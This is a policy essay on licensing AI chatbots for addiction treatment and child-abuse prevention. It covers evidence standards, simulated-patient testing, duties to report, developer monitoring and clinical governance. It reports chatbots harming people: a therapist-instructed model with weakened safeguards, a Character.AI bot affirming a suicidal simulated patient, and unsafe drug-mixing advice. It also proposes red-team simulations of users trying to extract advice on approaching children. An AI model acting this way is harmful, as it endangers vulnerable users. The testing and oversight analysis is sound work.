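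Smoking is also a relatively safe place to start, because a bad answer about cigarettes is rarely fatal in the short term. Researchers seem to have treated it that way. *New Doc on the Block* reviews AI that uses *motivational interviewing*, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. It lists four smoking studies, with 929 participants in total, that did not explicitly address safety.

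Generative chatbots for other drugs are at an earlier stage. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted chatbot for people recovering from addiction. Eight patients tried it and rated its usability 93 out of 100 on average. The team then built a generative version, which only experts tested. Its safety rules are stricter than a mental-health chatbot might need, because questions about overdose, withdrawal or buprenorphine doses can require urgent medical attention. Whether either version reduces drug use is unknown.

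Wang, Lee and colleagues are also testing the risks and feasibility of a generative coach for addiction recovery and HIV prevention (*Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, 2026). *Virtual Reality Therapy Assistants for Adjunctive Cue Exposure Training* (Kammler-Sücker, Heizmann and colleagues, October 2026) is only a plan for a technical feasibility study of AI assistants in alcohol treatment. None of these projects is a controlled trial of a generative chatbot for opioid addiction.

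Three other studies show how recruitment narrows the group a result applies to. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) recruited 23 smokers through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. A much larger trial compares QuitBot, a chatbot for quitting smoking, with a text-message programme, and Veeva's *an innovative conversational agent quitbot for smoking cessation* lists the trial's entry rules. *Reducing alcohol consumption in UK armed forces veterans* (Leightley, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-personalised messages in a drinking app, a simpler tool than a chatbot.

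| Study | Who took part | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, alcohol | 93 hospital patients aged 18 to 55 | People with another psychiatric or neurological illness, cognitive impairment or a family history of mental illness |
| QuitBot, smoking | 1,647 smokers | People who could not read English or were using other help to quit |
| Abroms and colleagues, smoking | 23 smokers | Anyone who did not use the online marketplace |
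| Leightley and colleagues, alcohol | 728 veterans | Three-quarters of the 2,871 who registered, because they did not use the app enough |
| Comulada and colleagues, generative version | Experts | All patients |

There are good reasons for most of these choices. If smokers are also using nicotine patches, researchers cannot easily tell what helped them. But the woman at the syringe service may well be depressed, use several drugs and stop replying for a fortnight, and any one of these could have kept her out of some of the studies. A licence application should list the kinds of people its trial excluded, and the licence should not cover them until a supervised pilot has included some of them.

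### Testing on simulated patients

Researchers can test a chatbot on simulated patients before they test it on real ones. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one AI model plays the therapist and another plays a patient with alcohol addiction.

The 15 simulated patients cover five types of alcohol addiction, identified in a large American survey, at three stages of readiness to change. Each has a history, a job, a family and ten ratings from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness, craving and confidence. When the therapist says something, the patient model interprets it in light of the character's beliefs, adjusts the ratings, records why they changed, chooses a way of coping, and then replies. For example, a patient who thinks he is beyond help may hear advice to stop drinking as an impossible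 demand, so his hopelessness rises from 4 to 5 and he replies sarcastically.

After each session, the model generates a journal of the patient's following week. It also determines whether any of ten bad outcomes occurred, including relapse, self-harm, dropping out and suicide, and how much the patient blames the therapist. Other AI evaluators score the conversation for the quality of the therapy and the relationship. They also check whether the therapist responded to a crisis by assessing the danger, calming the patient, recommending emergency services and alerting a human.

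Steenstra and colleagues compared six "therapists" by running each through 30 courses of up to four weekly sessions with simulated patients. One was a deliberately cruel AI, included to check that the system could recognise bad therapy. The system passed this check, since every patient left after the first session. The others were general and therapeutic chatbots from 2025 and an official booklet about drinking, which the patients read in instalments.

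| "Therapist" | Adverse outcomes | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with minimal instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash told to use motivational interviewing | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| GPT-5 told to use motivational interviewing | 362 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 |

The therapy instructions appear to have made GPT-5 worse, with two-thirds more adverse outcomes than without them. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist weakened the model's ordinary safeguards, though they did not test this explanation. The instructions did make GPT-5 more likely to check for danger. Tests should therefore use the clinic's exact model and instructions.

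The transcripts were more informative than the totals. One patient described his depression as being trapped in a flooded mine. Character.AI's chatbot discussed how to feel along the walls until the patient said that there was no longer a "me" to do the feeling. In another exchange, the chatbot agreed with a patient who compared himself to rubbish, and he killed himself after the session. A test of single answers would probably have missed this, because each reply sounds attentive and the harm builds over the conversation.

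The simulated rates of adverse outcomes are so high that they are hard to believe as predictions for real patients. Excluding the cruel AI's patients, 13 of 150 simulated patients (nearly 9%) killed themselves within about a month. Patients who read the booklet had an average of 16 adverse outcomes each. Even at these inflated rates, there were too few suicides to show a statistical difference between the therapists.

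The validation studies also don't establish whether the simulated patients are realistic. The patients' answers to standard questionnaires closely matched their assigned ratings, which shows that the model can keep to its role. Nine people with psychology or health-care backgrounds gave the patients an average realism rating of 3.77 out of 5, and some complained of overdramatic dialogue. The patient and therapist models may also interpret each other's messages more accurately than a person would.

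A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. Steenstra and colleagues argue that a model that encourages a simulated patient's delusion could do the same with a real patient, however crude the simulation. But a model that treats 15 simulated patients well may still fail another, and they say their method is not sufficient proof of safety for human use. A single score can also mislead. In their study, the cruel AI's patients had fewer recorded suicidal crises than the other chatbots' patients, probably because they left before they could mention one.

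Nobody seems to have built such a test for prevention work. The simulated men would need to vary in whether they had offended, whether they lived with children and how honest they were. Some should pretend to want help and then try to extract advice on getting near a child. A trial could not recruit such people, so simulation may be the only way to test the system on them. The model playing the patient might refuse the role. The testers would then need permission from its developer, and the fixed prohibition on sexual content involving children would still apply to both models.

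### Matching the evidence to the permission

Two existing scales could help an authority decide what evidence to require. The first, from a review of 160 chatbot studies by Yining Hua and colleagues, sorts studies into three tiers by what they test. According to SmarterArticles, studies in the bottom tier test whether the software works, those in the middle tier test whether people will use it, and those in the top tier test whether symptoms improve. Only 16% of the studies of chatbots built on large language models reached the top tier, compared with 47% of studies of all chatbots.

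The second scale, called GRADE, rates confidence in a body of evidence from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for problems such as inconsistent results. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* shows why an authority needs both scales. Its 11 studies were all randomised trials of whether depression improved, which puts them in Hua's top tier. But their results varied widely, the estimates were imprecise, and unfavourable trials may have gone unpublished, so the reviewers rated the evidence for clinical benefit as very low certainty.

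Neither scale covers what the chatbot is allowed to do, so the requirements below combine both scales with the four permission levels. Each level adds requirements to those listed above it.

| Permission level | Evidence to require | What would justify refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Expert review of several hundred answers, and simulated conversations | Dangerous errors that the applicant cannot fix |
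| 2. Hearing disclosures | A supervised pilot with a limited number of users, where staff read conversations the same day | Missed emergencies, excuses for abuse left unchallenged, or many users leaving after a disclosure |
| 3. Personal advice | A controlled trial against a credible alternative, with an outcome close to the one that matters | No benefit, or benefit only on a measure such as satisfaction |
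| 4. Decisions about medication, treatment or liberty | A trial of the decisions themselves, and continuing data on what happens to patients and others | Worse outcomes than clinicians achieve, or no reliable way to trace outcomes |

Testing for level 1 is manageable. In a study that SmarterArticles describes, 16 doctors graded 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions and judged 5% of Claude's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe. The rule of three applies to answers as well as people, so if experts find nothing unsafe in 300 varied answers, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1%. A popular service should therefore test thousands of answers.

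A level 2 pilot should be large enough to find common problems, though it will be too small to measure rare ones. With 300 users, a failure that affects one person in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Staff can also learn from near misses, such as a reply that a counsellor corrected before a user acted on it.

At level 3, the control group could use the same app with fixed lessons that serve as a placebo or deliver an older treatment. A few hundred people would be enough for a trial that measures a surrogate outcome. The authority should choose the outcome with the applicant before the trial starts, or the applicant may report whichever measure improved.

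Continuing to collect data is the only realistic way to study rare outcomes. If 20 clinics each took on 150 new patients a year and recorded the same outcomes, it would take them about four and a half years to reach the 13,470 patients needed to detect a fall from 5% to 4%. They would still need a comparison group, which they could get by drawing lots for the order in which clinics receive the chatbot, though such a trial needs more people because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. Over those years the clinics would also replace the model several times, so the result would apply more to a way of working than to a particular piece of software.

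### Is some help better than none?

People who want a lower threshold point out that the alternative is often no care. Comulada and colleagues note that only 6% of Americans aged 12 or over with a substance use disorder received treatment in 2021, and Li and colleagues report that about one in six people with alcohol addiction in China receive it. Some untreated people die each year that an authority waits for a trial. The authority will hear from families who lost someone after it approved a system, but not from those who lost someone because it was slow.

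This reasoning depends on where patients live and what care they need. In England, SmarterArticles reports, the typical talking-therapy service for anxiety and depression starts treatment 21 days after referral, so the alternative to a clinical chatbot for those patients is a therapist within weeks. The reasoning is stronger for prevention programmes and harm-reduction services, which are much scarcer. But for many people the realistic alternative is now an ordinary chatbot.

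The opposite argument is that a patient can accept the risk of an unproven treatment for himself, but not on behalf of a child he might abuse, who has no say in the decision. Delay also puts children at risk if the service would have worked. Since nobody knows whether a prevention chatbot would reduce abuse or increase it, concern for children supports testing it quickly and carefully more than it supports approving or refusing it.

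A failure could also damage other services. In the earlier example, the chatbot cuts offending from 5% to 4%, so 40 of 1,000 users would still offend. A newspaper could truthfully report that 40 men had abused children while using a government-licensed chatbot. Nobody, including the men themselves, could identify the ten it had stopped from offending. Politicians might respond by shutting down the chatbot and then the human-run programmes that had recommended it. This is a guess, but prevention programmes depend on public money and have few powerful supporters.

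The authority could reduce that danger by publishing, before the first patient joins, how many users it expects to commit offences even if the service works, and the number at which it would stop the service. This would take some courage and would not satisfy everyone, but people would at least find it harder to treat the first offence as proof of failure, and the service would find it harder to explain away a large number of offences.

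The threshold should therefore depend on who could be hurt. The woman who injects heroin bears most of the risk of bad advice herself, and she can weigh it against having no advice. A modest trial with checked drug information and a pharmacist on call could justify level 3 for her. With the two men, other people share the risk, so level 3 should wait for a controlled trial that shows a benefit beyond how the patient says he feels.

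## Confidentiality and the duty to report

A trial that asks men whether they have abused a child needs honest answers, and a man who could go to prison for his answer will want to know who will see it. In an ordinary clinic, the answer usually stays between him, the therapist and her notes. When an AI model takes part in the conversation, several organisations may hold a copy. Each may have a *duty to report*, a legal or contractual obligation to tell the authorities about past abuse or future danger.

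Suppose a man who fears acting on his attraction to children writes to a charity's chat service. The charity rents storage from a cloud company and uses a developer's hosted model. He writes that he abused his niece two years ago and that his sister has asked him to look after the girl on Saturday. His message describes a past crime and a possible future one, which the law often treats differently.

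### Everyone who may hold a copy

| Who | What they may store | Who can read it | What they must or may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | Browser history, screenshots | Anyone with his phone, including police with a warrant | Nothing |
| The charity | The conversation, perhaps his internet address | Counsellors and technical staff | Whatever local law requires of them |
| The cloud company | Encrypted copies, backups, access logs | Normally nobody, unless a court orders disclosure | Abuse images, if it discovers any |
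| The developer | His messages and the model's replies, for as long as the contract allows | Automated filters, then trained staff if a filter raises a flag | Abuse images, and dangers listed in its own policy |
| Police | Any report, plus what they obtain from the others | Investigators, lawyers, possibly a court | They decide whether to act |

The charity can avoid asking for his name and can discard his internet address, but it cannot delete what the developer has kept. If the charity ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer would never see the message, but the developer's monitoring would also not catch anyone who misused the service.

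In the United States, federal law requires online services to report any apparent abuse images they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. The law does not require services to search for these images, but OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. In the same six months, governments asked the company for the content of users' accounts 146 times. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 such requests in the previous half-year, and OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of them. Information about users therefore reaches the authorities much more often through developers' own reports than through government requests. But most of these reports probably concern images or attempts to create them, so they do not show how often a developer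 would report a confession in words.

### Three legal settings

In **Germany**, a doctor or psychotherapist who reveals a patient's secrets without good reason commits a crime. Von Franqué and colleagues explain that therapists in the German prevention network must keep past abuse and past possession of abuse images confidential unless there is an acute risk of sexual violence. A German therapist would tell nobody what the man did two years ago. She would treat his plan to babysit on Saturday as urgent, but if he agreed not to do it, she might not need to tell anyone about that either.

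In the **United States**, every state requires certain professionals, including therapists, to report suspected child abuse. Attraction to children is not in itself abuse, so a therapist need not report a man who has not acted on it. But this man has described a victim who is still a child, so a therapist who could identify him would almost certainly have to report him, whatever she thought about Saturday. In some states, such as Texas and New Jersey, everyone has this duty, so a programmer who read the message while fixing a fault might have to report it too.

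Legislators wrote reporting laws for people, so if a model answers a client and no human reads the conversation, nobody may have a duty to report. A charity could avoid the duty by making sure its counsellors never read these conversations, which could leave a child in danger unprotected. A licence should require a human to read any conversation in which the model detects that a child may be in danger.

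In the United States, a separate duty concerns future violence. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go and nobody warned her. He killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

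Other states have since adopted their own versions. Some require the therapist to act, others only permit it, and many limit the duty to serious threats against an identifiable person. The man's niece is identifiable, but he has not threatened her. He is afraid of what he might do, and a court could rule either way on whether that counts as a threat.

In New Zealand, therapists may tell the authorities about a risk but do not have to. Beggs Christofferson (2019), in *Is Preventive Treatment for Individuals With Sexual Interest in Children Viable*, asked 112 health professionals there about an imaginary client who confides a sexual interest in children and wants help. They generally felt comfortable and leaned towards keeping the confidence, although many misunderstood the law. Their thresholds for reporting varied widely, and neither profession nor background predicted them well, so a client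 has no good way to guess what a particular therapist will do.

| | The abuse two years ago | Babysitting on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The therapist keeps it confidential | She may tell others if the danger is acute |
| United States | She must report it | She may have to protect the child, depending on the state |
| New Zealand | She may report it if it bears on present risk | She may report it |

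An anonymous service may not know which of these rules applies to the person typing.

### Do reporting rules keep people away?

In the late 1980s, Maryland began to require psychiatrists to report child abuse that their adult patients disclosed. The psychiatrist Fred Berlin and colleagues (1991) studied the change at a Johns Hopkins clinic in *Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children*. Self-referrals by undetected abusers fell from about seven a year to none. Disclosures by patients already in treatment fell from about 21 a year to none, and the law did not help the authorities find more abused children. These falls to zero are hard to dismiss, even though the numbers are small and come from a single clinic, which Berlin ran.

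Therapists in California made a similar argument in court after a 2014 law required them to report patients who admitted viewing abuse images online. In *Mathews v. Becerra* (2019), the state's supreme court let their challenge proceed so that a lower court could examine whether the requirement protected children.

German patients guard their privacy even when the law protects it. Most of the patients von Franqué and colleagues studied refused to let the clinics request their criminal records or hospital reports. In Hamburg, 37 of the 122 people who entered the programme did not consent to detailed analysis of their data.

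But strict confidentiality may not be essential. Beggs Christofferson recommended a purpose-built service with a clear, published policy on when it would report. The Ministry of Social Development's *Preventing child sexual abuse* describes a prevention pilot that New Zealand's government later commissioned, which took self-referrals for a year from June 2022. The ministry reports that participants gained better self-control and had fewer risk factors for harmful behaviour. So some people will come forward even where therapists may report them. They may care as much about knowing the rules in advance as about complete secrecy.

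No study seems to have directly tested how a privacy notice affects whether people start a conversation with a chat service and what they disclose. A service could test this cheaply by randomly showing visitors one of two truthful notices, perhaps one short and one detailed, and comparing the results.

### Records of addiction treatment

American law protects the confidentiality of the woman who injects heroin better than that of either of the men. Since the 1970s, federal rules (42 CFR Part 2) have restricted what addiction-treatment programmes can reveal, because Congress feared that people would avoid treatment if police could use their records to prosecute them. A programme generally needs the patient's written consent to share her records. Nobody may use them against her in a criminal or civil case unless she consents or a court makes a special order. A 2024 revision lets her consent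 once to all future sharing for treatment, payment and the running of health services.

The exceptions include medical emergencies and reports of child abuse that state law requires. The rules have no general exception for Tarasoff warnings, so a programme that wants to warn someone may have to do so without revealing that the dangerous person is its patient.

Part 2 covers the records of federally assisted programmes that offer addiction treatment. A syringe service that prescribes buprenorphine probably qualifies, but one that only hands out equipment may not, and anything the woman tells an ordinary chatbot about her drug use falls outside the rules. Before a covered programme sends her messages to an AI company, it needs a written agreement that binds the company to the same limits. A company that reserves the right to pass conversations to the police may have to change its terms before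 it can sign.

### What developers report about children

Anthropic has committed to reporting abuse images, activity that helps people make or spread them, and situations in which a minor "may be at imminent risk" of sexual abuse or exploitation. This would apply to the charity's users even if the charity got Claude through a cloud provider. The man's past abuse may not count as an imminent risk, but the plan for Saturday might.

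OpenAI's 2025 rule is narrower. The company bans anyone who tries to create or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to NCMEC. The man has done neither. But a patient who pasted such an image into the chat to show his counsellor what he was struggling with would still break the rule.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a gentler first response for ChatGPT users who try to find abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT warns users and points them towards help, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's advisers included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Joel Scanlan, who evaluated the reThink chatbot. It is unclear how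 the new response fits with the 2025 rule. The warnings may be for people who search for material and the immediate reports for people who create or upload it, but a clinic should get OpenAI's answer in writing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on responding to disclosures of child sexual exploitation and abuse. If the guidance covers both victims and people who admit to abuse, it could provide much of what a prevention service needs to know.

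### What developers report about violence

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles threats. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. Staff investigate the more serious cases in depth, with advice from mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. They notify the police if they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

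OpenAI used to apply a stricter test before reporting users to the police. In June 2025 its systems flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, The Decoder reports. OpenAI banned the account, and the user opened another. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the criteria it had since adopted.

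OpenAI said it was restrained in referring users because doing so too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. An unannounced visit could also distress a patient in treatment, who might never confide in anyone again.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families have sued OpenAI in California for negligence. OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province has also sued, and alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI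 argued on 7 December 2026 that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

If the court agrees with OpenAI, a clinic that uses the company's model could be the only party with a Tarasoff duty. If the court disagrees, developers will have a strong reason to report more people, including patients.

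The same litigation shows that a conversation the user thought was private can become public. Days before OpenAI filed its motion, a judge refused to keep all the shooter's chats sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot normally force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in therapy. It remains unsettled whether this protection extends to conversations with a chatbot that a therapist supervises.

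OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many led to charges. Individual cases suggest that the referrals vary a good deal:

- A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded the places she often visited. OpenAI told the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to Park (2026), in a report for the Korean news site iNews24. A therapist would probably have had to act here too.
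- Police in Brazil arrested a farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. Rijo reports his lawyer's complaint that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies.
- A Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she planned to attack a sheriff's office. An Anthropic employee read the conversation and the company informed the police, who charged her. She said she had used Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).
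- Anthropic gave police the identities of users who had made five threats in Claude conversations against its own staff or offices. It did so even when its security staff doubted the threats, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026).

The lawyer's complaint matters for therapy because if a model prompts a patient to describe his worst violent fantasy and the police receive his description without the prompt, it will look like a plan.

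OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end a chat when somebody seems to be fixating on violence, and may pause the account if this keeps happening (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The man in the secure hospital, who keeps picturing an attack on another patient, fits that description. The company announced the change for ChatGPT, so a hospital that builds its own service should ask whether it applies there too.

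### A promise the supplier will not keep

Suppose the charity's website says, "We keep what you have done confidential. We act only if a child is in immediate danger." The man reads this, trusts it and writes about his niece. The developer's filter flags his message. A developer employee who has never heard of the charity decides that a child may be at risk and sends the text to the authorities. The developer doesn't know who the man is, so the police ask the charity for its records, which is how the charity first learns of the matter. If the charity has kept his IP address, it may have to hand it over.

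The charity described its own practice accurately but forgot about its supplier's. The man would not care about the distinction, and he might warn others on the kind of online forum where Jahnke and colleagues recruited their respondents. A service that depends on trust could lose much of its audience in a week.

A German clinic could have a legal problem too. German law lets clinicians use outside contractors who may see patients' secrets, but the clinicians must bind those contractors to secrecy. A developer that reserves the right to make its own reports would find it hard to agree to secrecy without exceptions.

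### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate filter would mostly flag people who are not about to hurt anyone. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 1%, or 100 people, pose an imminent risk. The filter has a *sensitivity* of 90%, so it flags 90 of those 100 people and misses ten. It has a *specificity* of 95%, so it correctly ignores 95% of the other 9,900 users and wrongly flags the remaining 495. The share of flags that are right is then:

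90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The result depends heavily on how rare the danger is and how often the filter wrongly flags harmless users. The table below keeps sensitivity at 90%, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Users at imminent risk | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
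| 1% | 60% | 90 | 3,960 | 2% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a prevention service that uses a filter built for the general public. Most of its users will mention children, sex and a fear of doing harm in the same conversation, so the filter would flag many of them as dangerous.

Filters do better with images. Newsroom America reports that when the company fal tested OpenAI's new image detector, human reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A reviewer can decide whether an image shows abuse by looking at it, but cannot know what will happen on Saturday from reading a sentence about it.

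### Who should read the flagged conversations?

If the service in the first example sent every flagged conversation straight to the police, 495 people would face an investigation because they had asked for help. Somebody has to read the conversations first, and the choice is mainly between the developer's staff and the clinic's.

The developer's reviewers are on duty at all hours and have no personal tie to the patient, but they have only the text and read it afterwards. A clinician may know the man's history. Even if he is anonymous, she can join the conversation, ask whether he will be alone with his niece, and help him think of an excuse to give his sister. This could protect the girl sooner than a report about a man nobody can identify.

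Suppose clinicians review all 585 flags, recognise 90% of the people who pose a risk and correctly dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They would pass on 81 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so about 77% of the reports would be right. They would also wrongly dismiss nine people who pose a risk, in addition to the ten the filter missed. This calculation assumes that the clinicians' mistakes are independent of the filter's, which is plausible if they can question the patient, but not if they only reread the message the filter misclassified.

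A therapist who has worked with a man for a year may not want to believe that he is dangerous, and her clinic may fear the publicity. Two of the men in the Berlin follow-up abused children again despite seeing therapists every week. Urgent flags should therefore go to both the patient's own clinician and a duty clinician from another service, and either should be able to make a report.

### The child-protection case for leaving monitoring alone

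Child-protection groups have good reason to resist any arrangement that weakens developers' monitoring. OpenAI says some users upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them in detail, some disguise such requests as fiction, and some open new accounts after a ban. If developers stopped monitoring therapy services, some of these people would claim to be patients. A developer can also notice the same behaviour across several services, whereas a clinic sees only its own users. When OpenAI finds evidence of ongoing abuse, it investigates further and sends NCMEC an additional report for priority handling, which may help the police reach a child.

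Genuine patients can also be dangerous, as reoffending in the German network shows. Checking criminal records would not reliably identify who needs monitoring, because 84% of convictions for child sexual abuse in New Zealand go to people with no known history of sexual offending, according to the Ministry of Social Development.

This case is overwhelming for images and for attempts to make them. Treatment needs neither, so developers should monitor a licensed service for both as closely as they monitor any other service. The case is weaker for written confessions, because men who expect a report may not confess, and then nobody learns about the niece. The Maryland figures support that prediction, but they are too few to prove it. A reasonable compromise is to leave every filter on and change only who reads flagged text first.

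OpenAI gives its image detector only to organisations that can review what it flags and report abuse to NCMEC, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains. A licence could likewise let a clinic review its own flags only if it has clinicians available to read them and a working process for reporting to the authorities.

### Terms that could reconcile the duties

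The licence should let users stay anonymous at first, but the developer should know who the deployer is. The developer would hold the clinic's licence number, the name of the accountable clinician and a telephone number that somebody answers at any hour.

Both organisations should keep conversations only briefly. The clinic might delete anonymous chats after 30 days, unless a safety review is still open or the police have made a lawful request. The developer could delete unflagged text sooner. Patients in regular treatment would have ordinary medical notes, which the law usually requires a clinic to keep for years. The drawback of short retention is that a patient who complains about bad advice three months later may find that the evidence has gone.

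When the developer's filter flags text, the developer should send the flag to the clinic first. The clinic might have one hour to respond if the danger seems imminent, or a day otherwise. If the clinic doesn't respond, or its response leaves the developer still believing a child is in danger, the developer should follow its own policy. This term could not override the law, so an American clinician who reads about the niece would still have to report what she knows, even if that doesn't include a name.

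The service should state every exception to confidentiality before the user types anything. A notice might read: "We do not ask for your name. If a child or anyone else is in danger now, or if you send us abuse images, we or the company that supplies our software may tell the authorities." An American version would add that counsellors must report past abuse of a child. Some men will leave after reading the notice, which is a real loss, but those who stay will know what they are risking.

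Developers should also give notice before they widen their reporting rules, so that clinics can update what they tell patients. OpenAI rewrote its referral criteria within months, and a clinic's privacy notice could become inaccurate just as quickly.

A developer may well refuse these terms. After Tumbler Ridge, few company lawyers would agree to wait an hour for a clinic to respond when a child might be hurt in the meantime. Legislators could make agreement more likely by protecting a developer from lawsuits if it promptly passes a flag to a licensed clinic, and by making the clinic liable if it ignores the flag.

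## Supervision after a licence is granted

A licence is based on tests of a service at one point in time. Afterwards, the developer updates the model, trained staff leave, and patients write things that nobody thought to test. Health services manage these changes through *clinical governance*, a routine for finding mistakes, correcting them and taking accountability for them.

### One mistake and what follows

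Suppose a licensed syringe service runs a chatbot at level 3. On Monday night it tells the woman who injects heroin that taking ketamine as well carries little risk, much as o4-mini did in HRIPBench. On Tuesday she mentions this to an outreach worker, who files an incident report. The named clinician reads it that morning, phones the woman to correct the advice, and stops the chatbot from answering any questions about combining drugs.

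The clinician, a pharmacist and an engineer then review the case and find that the woman had used a street name for ketamine. The chatbot failed to match the name with the pharmacist's checked material, so it answered from the model's general knowledge. The team searches the other stored conversations for street names and finds six more unchecked answers. The engineer adds the names, the team repeats the safety tests, and the clinician switches the answers back on. A month later, the clinician repeats the search to see whether the correction worked. If the fault returns and nobody can explain it, she or the health authority should suspend the service.

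The audit can cover only stored conversations, so a service that deletes anonymous chats after 30 days needs to learn of mistakes within that time. The service learned of this mistake because the woman happened to talk to somebody.

### The manufacturer's file and the clinic's

The National Health Service in England applies two standards to health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the product. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Both must also keep a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the software could hurt a patient, how severe and likely each one is, and what reduces the risk. They use the log to write a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

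| | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Deploying organisation (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hazard | The chatbot misses a description of an overdose | The chatbot raises an alarm in an office that is empty at night |
| Before launch | Writes a safety case and gives it to customers | Writes its own, for its own patients and staff |
| When the product changes | Revises the safety case | Reassesses the risk before using the new version |
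| After an incident | Investigates the product and warns other customers | Investigates what happened locally and tells the manufacturer |

An authority should ask for both the manufacturer's and the clinic's safety files, because the manufacturer cannot know when the clinic's office is empty, and the clinic may not know how often the chatbot misses an overdose. AI products usually also involve a third company, which supplies the model. If a start-up builds a therapy app on an OpenAI model, the start-up is the manufacturer and has to argue that a model it cannot inspect is safe. A hospital that builds its own chatbot has to meet both the manufacturer's and the clinic's standards. A charity that works outside the health service may not have to meet either, and a licence could fill that gap. The standards also require documents rather than a minimum level of accuracy, and even a long hazard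 log is only useful if someone reads it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than most places in supervising AI that treats patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a professional regulator can agree to waive particular rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's AI begin issuing first prescriptions for acne.

Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the second-stage reviews are daily. The AI works from facial images and structured answers, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments,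 and does not treat severe acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla lasts a year (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and it can change its safety plan only if every party signs.

Two earlier pilots cover prescription renewals, Doctronic's for 192 common medicines and Legion's for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's pilot.

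| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Start a skin treatment | Renew common medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines |
| Physician approves in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
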